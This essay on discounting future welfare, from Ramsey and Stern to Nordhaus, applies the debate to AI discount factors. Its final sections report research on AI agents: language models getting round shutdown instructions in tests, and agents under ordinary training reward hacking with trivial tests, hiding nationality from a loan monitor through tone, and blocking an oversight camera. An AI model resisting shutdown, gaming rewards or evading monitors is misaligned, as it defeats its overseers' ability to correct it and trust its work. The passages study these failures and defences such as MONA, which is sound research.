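Someone who accepts impartiality may still think that Stern's 0.1% is too low. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A philosopher's guide to discounting*, argues that Stern's own reasoning leads to a higher figure, because extinction is only one of the outside events that can stop a policy from producing its benefits. Ramsey worried that wars and earthquakes would destroy a society's savings. But these risks vary from project to project, since a war might destroy a sea wall without reversing past cuts in carbon emissions. It therefore seems reasonable to use a common rate for extinction and estimate the other risks separately, although 0.1% is still a guess about an unprecedented event.

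### How much an impartial society would save

Unlike money sent to another place, money saved for the future can grow. Greaves compares the sacrifices this may require of an impartial saver with the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give away most of their wealth. That wealth would at least go to people in desperate need, whereas the saver may have to give up just as much for people who will be richer anyway, because each dollar saved turns into several.

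Ramsey met this problem in his own theory. He supposed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called bliss, and asked how fast a society should save to reach it. John Maynard Keynes suggested a simple way to find the answer. If a family saves £300 a year and then spends one pound more, it delays its whole progress towards bliss by 1/300 of a year. The extra pound is worth spending only if it brings at least 1/300 of the yearly gap between bliss and the family's present enjoyment. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should spend £200 and save £300, which he admitted was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow later calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save over two-thirds of their income.

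The economist Partha Dasgupta pressed the point against Stern. (Nordhaus's criticism, that Stern's rate is out of line with market returns, is a separate one.) In the simplest model, all output comes from capital, which always earns a return r. A society that saves a share s of its output adds to its capital at the rate sr, and consumption grows at that rate too. Putting g = sr into the Ramsey rule gives r = δ + ηsr, and therefore

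s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With r = 4% and Stern's values, s is 3.9/4, or 97.5%. People today would live on one-fortieth of what they produce.

| Pure time preference (δ) | Saving at η = 1 | Saving at η = 2 | Saving at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 1% | 75% | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 3% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

If δ = 0 and η = 1, the formula implies that every generation should save everything, so none ever consumes, just as Hutter's agent never takes its holiday.

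But the table also shows that the high saving rates depend on η as well as δ. Raising η from 1 to 2 roughly halves the saving rate, and Dasgupta is among the economists who conclude that η should be higher, rather than that δ should be well above zero. With η = 2, Stern could still give future welfare equal weight, but his discount rate would rise from 1.4% to 0.1% + 2.6% = 2.7%. It is less clear whether he would also have to recommend less action on climate change. A higher η gives more weight to harm that falls on the poor, and Greaves points out that some victims of climate change may be poorer than the people who pay to prevent it.

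The model is also rather extreme, with no technical progress and a 4% return on capital however much of it there is. Suppose instead that the return falls as capital accumulates, and that technology raises consumption by 1.3% a year. A society with Stern's values would invest until the return fell to 1.4%, then save only enough for its capital to keep pace with growth. If capital receives a third of all income, the capital stock is then worth about 24 years' income, and adding 1.3% to it each year takes about 31% of income, which is high but far below 97.5%.

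Another reply, which Greaves credits to Cowen and Parfit among others, is that equal value does not entail an unlimited duty. One can believe that it would be better if people gave away most of their income and still deny that they must. *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon* (de Ávila Peres, 2024), a working paper from Brazil's central bank, also separates the question of how to value the future from the question of what to do about it. Defenders of a positive δ can answer that their formula is meant to identify the most advisable policy, all things considered, rather than to measure impartial value, so limits on sacrifice belong inside it. The philosopher Paul Kelleher argues, and Mintz-Woo agrees, that a positive δ need not imply that welfare matters less because it comes later, since it may reflect how much a zero rate would demand of people alive today.

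Even so, δ is a clumsy way to protect people from excessive demands. At δ = 3%, one unit of welfare today outweighs 19 units in a century, whether the present generation has already made great sacrifices or has made none and wants to avoid a trivial one. A limit on how much anyone has to save would protect people without giving later harms less weight.

### Futures without end

Unlike the Earth's surface, time may also go on for ever. Without discounting, almost any tolerable endless future has infinite total welfare, so comparing totals fails, as it did for the data-centre controllers.

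Strict impartiality leads to a contradiction if the future is infinite. Suppose that good and bad generations alternate for ever, with welfare of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Improving the second generation's lives gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. This should be an improvement, because it benefits one generation and harms none. But both futures contain infinitely many good generations and infinitely many bad ones, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and someone who gives no weight to dates should rank them equally.

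A weaker form of impartiality, under which swapping any finite number of generations makes no difference, avoids this contradiction. But Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965 found conflicts between equal treatment and other conditions that look reasonable, such as continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes to a future should not cause jumps in its ranking. A positive δ removes the difficulty, as long as welfare at any one time has an upper limit.

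One way to resist that conclusion is to give up continuity. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can then treat generations equally, although his proof did not give a usable formula. Another way is to reply that humanity will die out. Stern's 0.1% annual extinction risk implies an expected future of about a thousand years, so expected total welfare is finite even without pure time preference.

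Dasgupta's reply is the most useful in practice. Even if endless futures require a positive δ, any positive number will do, including one too small to change any policy. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year. The requirement therefore doesn't justify choosing 1% in particular, just as the need for convergence doesn't justify engineers' choosing a γ of 0.99.

### Favouring people who are close to us

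Other critics reject the argument's impartial starting point. Most people think parents may do more for their own child than for a stranger's. Arrow, and later Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn, suggested that a generation may likewise favour itself and its nearest successors. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ with "some traction". Mogensen defends it and notes that moral philosophers have paid it little attention. The only sustained critical discussion Mogensen knows of takes up about a page of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

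A constant δ fits the premise badly, though the premise itself is hard to deny. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on an academic group blog, points out that generations overlap, so pure time preference also gives less weight to younger people alive now. At a rate of 3%, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, which few grandparents would see as favouring their family.

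Discounting matches partiality no better over longer periods. At a δ of 1%, a person living 300 years from now counts about 2.7 times as much as one living 400 years from now, although both are strangers to us. Partiality is also a better excuse for failing to help than for doing harm. Parents may buy shoes for their own child and not for the child next door, but they may not take the neighbour's shoes. Emitting carbon that will flood someone's home looks more like doing harm than failing to help.

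A defender of partiality could drop the constant rate and give extra weight only to the next two or three generations, but that would be time-inconsistent, as Ramsey saw in 1928. His contemporaries would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the low rate for distant years, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher rate for near years. So partiality can probably justify some extra weight for people close to us, but it has trouble justifying the constant annual rate that economists use.

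### What follows for someone who sets γ

A town might use an agent to set its monthly limit on groundwater pumping. The agent's reward is the residents' total welfare that month, and its designer leaves the discount factor γ at 0.99. If discounted return is the real objective, a resident's welfare in ten years counts about 30% as much as it does now, and in fifty years about one four-hundredth as much. The designer has in effect chosen a pure time preference of about 13% a year.

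On the impartial view, this choice needs a justification other than when the welfare occurs. Rising wealth is not one, because the reward already measures welfare and so should already reflect any effect of wealth. The risk of extinction justifies only a little discounting. With monthly steps, Stern's rate of 0.1% a year for that risk corresponds to a γ of about 0.99992. If the reward were the money value of the water, his full 1.4% rate would give a γ of about 0.9988, which is still a far longer horizon than the default.

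The designer can still train the agent with a γ below 0.99992, provided that the designer compares the resulting policies by the residents' welfare without pure time preference. A lower γ may well produce a better pumping policy, as it did for the foraging agent. The view is less decisive when all the welfare belongs to one patient, who may be entitled to give priority to the next few months.

Equal weight also does not require the agent to maximize total welfare. The town could guarantee every household a minimum supply, even if cutting off that minimum would leave later residents slightly better off overall. The agent does not have to do the long-range planning itself. Hydrologists could work out how much water the town can take each year without draining the aquifer, and the agent could share out that amount from month to month.

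## The view that the rate should come from markets and observed choices

Many economists think an analyst should not choose δ on everyone's behalf, even by setting it to zero on moral grounds, because people already show how they weigh the present against the future when they save, borrow and invest. Economists call this the descriptive approach, and they call setting the rate on ethical grounds the prescriptive approach. The labels go back to the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Kelleher points out in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* (2017) that the labels are imperfect because both camps use their rates to recommend policy.

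Nordhaus, the approach's best-known defender, makes two arguments. He argues that funding a project that returns less than the market leaves future people poorer than investing the money at the market rate would. He also argues that analysts have no mandate to replace the public's preferences with their own. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* traces these arguments to two principles, opportunity cost and consumer sovereignty, which coexisted uneasily in economics for many years. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other, and the two fail under different conditions.

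### How Nordhaus arrives at 5.5%

The 2007 version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model, DICE, has a pure time preference δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and consumption growth of about 2% a year. The Ramsey rule then gives

r = 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%

(The 5% that Greaves lists for him uses a δ of 1%.) This looks like Stern's calculation with different inputs, but Nordhaus works in the opposite direction. He starts with r, the return that investors earn after inflation, for which he cites estimates clustering around 6%. He then chooses δ and η together so that the model roughly reproduces the observed return. Since δ = r − ηg, many pairs will do:

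| η | δ needed for r = 5.5% at 2% growth | r if growth falls to 1% | r if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 2.75 | 0% | 2.75% | 0% |

All three rows fit the same market, including the last, which gives future welfare equal weight. So the 1.5% does not measure how much less people care about later welfare. The choice of row makes no difference while growth stays at 2%, but it matters a good deal if growth slows.

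An analyst who infers people's impatience, δ, from observed behaviour must choose which behaviour to use to estimate η, and the choice changes the result. Greaves reports that people's insurance purchases suggest an η between 2 and 4. If the British government wanted every taxpayer to make an equal sacrifice, its income tax implied an η of about 2 in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s. With r at 5.5% and growth at 2%, an η of 1.3 implies a δ of 2.9%, while an η of 4 implies a δ of −2.5%, meaning that people care more about later welfare than earlier welfare.

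Under the prescriptive approach, η expresses a moral judgment. The economist Anthony Atkinson imagined carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. If the two people have £50,000 and £20,000, accepting a leak of up to 60% implies an η of 1. Nordhaus's η of 2 implies accepting a leak of up to 84%. Descriptivists don't have to defend that figure, because they choose η to match the market return.

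Nordhaus's (2007) *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* argues that Stern's case for drastic immediate action depends decisively on a near-zero time discount rate (δ) and a particular utility function. Nordhaus also accuses Stern of inconsistency. If the market return were only 4%, Stern's growth forecast of 1.3% and η of 1 would require a δ of 2.7%. Keeping δ at 0.1% would require an η of 3.

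The charge against Stern succeeds only if the Ramsey rule has to reproduce the market return, as it would if society were already saving the right amount. If people save too little for the future, capital stays scarce and its return stays above the rate the rule gives for ethically chosen parameters. Stern can accept a market return of 4% and reply that the gap is a sign of too little saving.

### A dollar of prevention against a dollar invested

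The opportunity-cost argument does not depend on any of these parameters. Suppose that $1 spent on climate policy now prevents $10 of harm in 100 years. The same dollar invested at 3% after inflation would grow to $19.22. People then could use $10 to make up for the harm and have $9.22 left. Or people today could invest 52 cents, which would grow to $10, and spend the other 48 cents on themselves.

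This argument does not assume that later people matter less. Both payoffs arrive in the same year, so comparing them does not require a discount rate, and even someone with a δ of zero should prefer the larger one. Cowen (2007) notes in *Caring about the Distant Future* that economists who reason this way typically have in mind a project with costs and benefits in dollars, such as a dam or a new bus line. The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg applied the argument to climate change, objecting that many unfunded development projects in poor countries offer higher returns than mitigation.

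Nordhaus has a version of this argument in which no generation sacrifices anything. The present generation cuts emissions as far as his model recommends and borrows enough to compensate itself for the cost. Later generations inherit a cooler planet and the debt. If the cuts earn more than the market return, later people can repay the debt and still be better off, so he writes that the policy "by construction must be Pareto-improving". A $1 project that prevents $30 of harm in a century passes this test, because repaying the loan at 3% costs $19.22. A $1 project that prevents only $10 of harm fails, because it would leave people in a century $9.22 worse off than without it. Nordhaus says that Stern's programme fails in the same way.

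This is a strong argument against choosing a poor investment over a better one. But an agency can face another question, which is whether to spend the dollar on prevention or let people consume it today. Greaves separates the two, and the example shows why it matters:

| Use of $1 today | Payoff in 100 years | Present value at 1.4% | Present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consume it | None | $1.00 | $1.00 |
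| Prevent the harm | $10 | $2.49 | $0.52 |
| Invest it at 3% and pass it on | $19.22 | $4.79 | $1.00 |

Investing the dollar is better than spending it on prevention at either rate. Whether prevention is better than consumption depends on the rate, so the ethical dispute still applies to that choice. If an agency rejects the project at 3% and people today consume the dollar instead, people in a century get neither the prevention nor the fund.

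### Whether anyone invests the money and passes it on

Official analysis usually applies what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The US government's working group on the social cost of carbon reasoned this way in 2010, when it defended market rates partly on the ground that they determine the returns on money "potentially set aside today" for people harmed by climate change.

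Kelleher thinks it matters little whether the winners from a project could compensate the losers, because compensation that is never paid does not improve anyone's life. A move from one state of the world to another can also pass this compensation test even when the move back passes too. Goulder and Williams, the economists whose work Kelleher builds on, would use the market rate for the compensation test and the Ramsey rate to judge whether a project raises social welfare. They think either question may matter.

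Parfit argues in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that compensation may be impossible even for a government that wants to pay it. If a policy raises the number of genetic deformities, nobody may be able to tell which ones it caused. The same difficulty would arise with a flood that past emissions had made somewhat more likely.

A compensation fund would also have to last a century without any government spending it on something else. If the chance of that happening is 1% each year, the expected payment falls from $19.22 to about $7, less than the $10 of harm. The expected payment is less than the harm whenever the annual chance is above about 0.65%. Prevention has risks too, but a later government cannot reverse emissions cuts that have already been made.

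Kelleher also reports that von Below and two colleagues examined the consumption path that Nordhaus's model ranks highest. On that path, early generations consume more than under business as usual and later ones consume less, at least into the twenty-third century. This is awkward for Nordhaus, because the path does not itself pass the gains on to the people who bear the later damage. His borrowing scheme is a separate proposal, which someone would have to carry out.

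Defenders can answer that compensation does not need a special fund, because investment today makes later people richer in general, with better machines, roads and medicine. This is reasonable when the same people receive the wealth and suffer the harm. But the heirs of today's investors may live in Zurich while the flood is in Bangladesh. With η = 1, $10 of harm to someone with a fifth of the heirs' income counts as much as $50 of harm to the heirs, so the heirs' extra $19.22 does not offset it.

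Even the $19.22 may be too high, because it is the investor's private return. Broome objected in 1992 that private investment usually adds greenhouse gases, and that the private return leaves out the damage they cause. If the investment's emissions caused $12 of damage in the hundredth year, society would gain only $7.22, a return of about 2% a year, and the prevention project would be the better choice. This correction is straightforward when all the damage falls in one year, but when it is spread over centuries, the analyst has to weigh harms at different dates. That requires a discount rate, which was supposed to come from the market. Kelleher regards this as decisive against using private returns as the social rate.

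Parfit's objection that nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of a view also applies to this argument. In *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future*, Broughel (2018) likewise criticises the method for assuming that "all benefits are just like cash".

Economists can accept the valid part of the argument by counting lost investment as a cost of the project. Suppose the analyst discounts consumption at 1.4%, ignores emissions from other investments and finds that 30% of the dollar spent on the project would otherwise have been invested at 3% and passed on. The project then costs people 70 cents of consumption today and $5.77 in a century, for a total present value of about $2.14. Its benefit has a present value of $2.49, so it passes. It would fail if it displaced more than about 39 cents of such investment per dollar. An agency can try to estimate how much investment a project displaces without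 deciding how much future people matter, because the amount displaced is a question of fact.

### Which market, and whose savings

"The market rate" is also a simplification, because shares, government bonds and credit cards all have different rates. The $10 project breaks even at about 2.3%, so it passes easily at 1%, a plausible return on a safe bond after inflation. At the 6% that Nordhaus cites, the prevented harm is worth less than 3 cents today, and at a credit card's 20% it is worth practically nothing.

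Part of the difference is payment for risk. Shares have to offer more than safe bonds on average because they tend to lose value in recessions, when people can least afford it. Whether a climate project resembles a share or a bond depends on the conditions in which it pays off. If it prevents the most damage in futures where people are already poor, it works more like insurance, and investors accept low returns on insurance. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's very low rate but also thought that economists were much less sure than they appeared about which interest rate suited climate change. This is a large concession, because the descriptive approach was meant to replace a moral dispute with an observation.

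Future people also take no part in these markets. Someone born in 2090 cannot buy a bond today or pay power companies to emit less now. Living people save for their children, so the market reflects some concern for later generations, but the money parents leave to their own children does not show how much they care about flood victims elsewhere.

Among the living, a market gives more influence to people with more money. *Discounting Nordhaus* (Michl 2008) makes this point with classical growth theory, which distinguishes workers from the capitalists who own the capital. In that theory the Ramsey equation describes how capitalists save, so an analyst who infers society's preferences from the return on capital gives the social planner the capitalists' preferences. Readers who prefer a different theory of growth need not accept so stark a result, but people with no savings have little effect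 on the return to saving.

### The analyst's mandate

In the argument from democracy, market rates show how much people are willing to give up for the future, and a democratic government should respect this. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by taking the viewpoint of a world planner. Weitzman called Stern's insistence on a near-zero δ paternalistic. Such complaints rest on a principle the economist Stephen Marglin stated in 1963, that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens.

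This worry is serious because Stern's δ was a moral judgment made by a small group of unelected experts, and the policies built on it could cost people a great deal. But interest rates are weak evidence of what the public wants for later generations. A man who borrows at 20% to pay for a holiday is trading his own future consumption for consumption now, which doesn't show whether he thinks his government should let a stranger's house flood in 2120. Greaves notes that Nordhaus himself distinguishes impatience within a life from the weighing of different people's lives.

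Even a genuine majority view would not settle the moral question. Parfit separates two questions: whether a community is justified in caring less about later effects, and whether its government should override the community if it does care less. Democracy bears on the second question. If a majority wanted an aggressive war and did not care about the foreigners the war would kill, that would not show that they were right not to care. A government may also be a trustee for the unborn, as Pigou held, as well as an agent of voters.

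The charge of paternalism is also weaker if Stern was giving advice. Broome, along with Cowen and Parfit, replies that a document like the Stern Review is for voters and ministers to debate, and that such debate is part of democracy. An analyst who presents results at several rates and explains what each assumes does not override anyone, but an official who writes a single rate into binding guidance is more open to the charge, whether the rate came from a philosopher or from the bond market.

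Choosing to follow the market is itself a value judgment. Nordhaus wrote that the rates philosophers find acceptable are "irrelevant to determining the appropriate discount rate to use", but calling a rate "appropriate" is a judgment about which rate should be used. Observation can show that capital earned 6%, but not that a government should discount the damage from a flood in 2120 at 6%. The IPCC's 1995 report was inconsistent on this point. Its chapter on discounting warned that overriding market prices on ethical grounds invites inconsistency, while its summary for policymakers called the choice of rate "also a question of values". Most of the specialists whom Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed in *Discounting Disentangled* thought that both observed rates and ethical considerations should inform the choice.

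### Learning patience from what people do

Engineers could also take the descriptive approach to AI by having a system infer γ from people's behaviour instead of choosing it themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the rewards that would explain someone's choices, and a program can estimate a discount factor in a similar way.

Suppose a budgeting assistant sees its user repeatedly choose £50 now over £55 next week. If the user discounts exponentially, γ must be below about 0.91 a week, so a pound in a year's time gets less than 1% of the weight of a pound today. The assistant would then advise against almost any pension. Yet the same user, like many people in the experiments on hyperbolic discounting, might choose £55 in 53 weeks over £50 in 52. An assistant that learned only from choices like this one would infer a γ above 0.91. The engineer has to decide which choices to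 infer γ from, much as Nordhaus has to decide whether to base the rate on returns from bonds or shares.

People often regret present bias, the extra weight they give to whatever is available immediately. An assistant that copied this bias could consistently apply a preference that the user acts on only occasionally. It could also mistake hardship for impatience, since the user may take the £50 because the rent is due. de Ávila Peres similarly objects that, in climate economics, preferences observed in markets are shaped by self-interest and cognitive biases rather than by political deliberation.

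Observed choices are ambiguous in a similar way to the Ramsey rule. The patient who skips a drug to avoid a day of side effects may have a daily γ of 0.99 and value the benefit in ten months at 10 points. But a patient with a daily γ of 0.999 who values that benefit at only 1.3 points would also skip the drug. The first may need help keeping to a plan, while the second may need better information about the drug or may be right about what it is worth to them. An assistant would have to ask why a patient skipped the drug, because the choice alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

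The objection to paternalism is stronger here than in climate policy, because the assistant serves one adult whose own money or health is at stake. An engineer who replaces the user's impatience with a γ of 0.999 may impose more patience than the user would want even after thinking it over. Asking the user to set savings goals in advance, and letting them change those goals later, would respect their judgment better than either discount factor. It would not help the town that shares out groundwater, because residents' credit card debts don't show how much water they should leave for future residents.

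## The view that AI systems should be given short horizons

Some AI safety researchers would give agents short horizons out of concern for the future. If training counts only the next few steps, an agent gains nothing from a plan whose benefits come later, such as hiding a mistake from its supervisors or making itself hard to switch off. People plan for the long term, leaving the agent to carry out the next piece of work. A low γ in such a system is a safety measure and does not imply disregard for a patient's health in ten years or for people not yet born.

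### Why patient agents tend to keep their options open

A switched-off agent can't do much towards any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn this observation into theorems about Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. These processes are the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states that each have a reward. They keep the layout of the states fixed, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions make a given action best.

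An agent may face a choice between switching off, which leads to a state it can never leave, and staying on, which leads to several rooms where it could settle for good. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice in the long run, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the rooms makes staying on the best choice instead. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least half favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this share to at least three-quarters in a small example with three places to settle besides shutdown. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

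The discount factor determines how much those rooms matter to the agent. Suppose there are 99 rooms at the end of a corridor, and every state, including shutdown and each step of the corridor, has a random reward between 0 and 1. For a corridor of k steps, the chance that switching off is the better choice is 0.5 − 0.49γᵏ:

| γ | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
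| 0.9 | 5.9% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 32% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Approaching 1 | 1% | 1% |

A short horizon makes an agent less likely to avoid shutdown only if the benefits of staying on lie beyond that horizon. At γ = 0, an agent choosing between shutdown and access to 99 rooms compares only the next reward on each side, so it is equally likely to choose either. As γ approaches 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the 99 rooms and nearly always stays on. A γ of 0.9 makes rooms 100 steps away practically irrelevant, but does little to stop the agent from avoiding shutdown when the rooms are one step away.

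Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, finds a similar trade-off using a different argument, proving that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and someone will switch it off in 100 steps unless it acts now. Preventing this is worth γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ) to the agent, which is about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9, 37 at 0.99 and 905 at 0.999.

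### What the theorems leave open about trained systems

None of this shows that a system trained with γ = 0.999 will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove their result about shutdown only for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. They also prove that keeping options open tends to be best at every γ, but only where the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, a condition that few environments meet exactly. They conjecture, but do not prove, the more alarming claim that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

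All these results concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent observes only part of its environment. Engineers also choose reward functions deliberately, so a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can reward it for doing so, however rare such reward functions may be.

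In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) attacks the counting argument with a thought experiment. An engineer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. By the same counting, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. Either engineers have an easy way to make agents safe, or the number of available states is a poor guide to where a real agent would go. Thorstad also points out that "power" in the theorems means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could use to save whales.

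Some trained systems avoid shutdown in tests. In an experiment discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of it. The experiment compared prompts, not training horizons, so it can't show whether patience affected the result.

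The link between γ and power-seeking is therefore a reason to be cautious about very patient agents that become very good at maximising their rewards. It is a much weaker basis for predicting how any particular system will behave.

### Training one step at a time

An agent with γ = 0 and no other guidance would be useless for most work, because it would never do anything merely to prepare for a later step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a solution in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). They designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining steps that would not have been enough on their own.

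Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a program it will write next.
2. An overseer estimates how much this action will help with the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more of that approval, plus any immediate reward. It passes nothing back from later steps.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the process repeats.

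In state s, training therefore favours the action a with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. This is the ordinary objective with γ = 0 and an extra term that represents foresight. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, because the overseer may approve of each step as part of one. But if an action is useful only because it sets up a trick ten steps later, and the overseer sees no good in it, the agent gets no credit for it.

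Farquhar and colleagues show formally that training gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so engineers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge properly.

### Three tests and a follow-up

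Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning allowed a later reward to reinforce an earlier action.

In a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training it learned to write trivial tests. For example, it would check repeatedly that an empty list produces an empty list, then write a program that always returned an empty list. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to program badly at the start to leave room for improvement,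 and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

The loan task tested hidden reasoning. The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that avoided the penalty but still used nationality, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance barely changed, and was about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

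The third environment was a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. A second box adds 1 to the reward and each extra step subtracts only 0.01, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode does better by blocking the camera. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera and push in both.

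The protection depends on how the overseer judges the agent's work. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen model finished the job. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. Using real outcomes would normally improve the overseer's judgment, but here it rewarded the agent for a trick the overseer had not understood.

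Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, looked more closely at the box-pushing task. In the original team's released data, ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA with ideal approval ended with 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. The best of these runs had no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It also ran for only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The result does suggest that building a good overseer may be harder than shortening the horizon.

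### What a short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom the program beat in 2016. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. It is less clearly a loss when an agent runs a company's accounts, because a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or fraudulent.

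This drawback matters more as tasks get longer. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task involves 2,000 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take nearly 17 hours. The quality of many early decisions, such as how to organise a database, also becomes clear only much later. Developers could train a model to give the approval, but Heath's results show how much performance may then depend on that model. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. Thorstad argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem sacrifice a lot of performance to prevent a danger for which more evidence is still needed.

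A compromise is to train the system to consider only a fixed number of steps ahead, M, and leave everything after that to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use a hard cutoff, so even a very large reward after step M has no direct weight. This is useful here, but it makes a cutoff dangerous when an agency is weighing a disaster in the next century. In the box-pushing task, a somewhat longer horizon made up for noisy approval without bringing back the cheating, but it isn't obvious how a developer would find the right length when cheating is hard to see.

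The overseer of a short-horizon AI doesn't need to know how to do the work it helps with. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within about a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate reward proposes the next step, and the person rewards proposals that look sound. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI can help reach a distant goal without sharing that goal. If the person is a poor judge, the likely result is a plan that looks good and fails, which is better than having an AI pursue its own long-term aims.

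Carlsmith concedes that some important tasks may be too hard even to check, and that companies may find it more profitable to train agents on long-term goals. Developers may also fail to produce the short-sighted agent they intended. Predicting whether an overseer will approve of an action can require thinking about its distant consequences, so a system trained with γ = 0 may become quite good at long-range planning. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create for multi-step cheating. A model could have acquired a tendency to cheat elsewhere, and a deployed model's actual patience has to be measured separately.

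### The overseer's horizon

The moral objection to short horizons is that the agent gives no weight to later harm. Carlsmith's example is drinking water that becomes poisonous in a century. An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to avoid causing this unless its overseer disapproves of the actions that lead to it, but an overseer can do that. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with building bombs may train it only on short conversations, yet the company wants a refusal even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. The reward for an episode of a few minutes is then based on a judgment that covers at least a decade.

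Someone who thinks future welfare should count equally can therefore support an agent with γ = 0, provided that the overseer counts future welfare equally. Suppose the town that manages its groundwater trains its agent with MONA. Pumping more would add 10 units of welfare this month but lower residents' welfare by 30 units in ten years. An overseer who applies a discount factor of 0.99 a month counts the later loss as about 9 units and approves. An overseer who discounts only for Stern's 0.1% annual risk of extinction counts it as nearly 30 and refuses. The overseers agree on the facts and both agents have γ = 0, but only the first overseer's agent learns to pump more.

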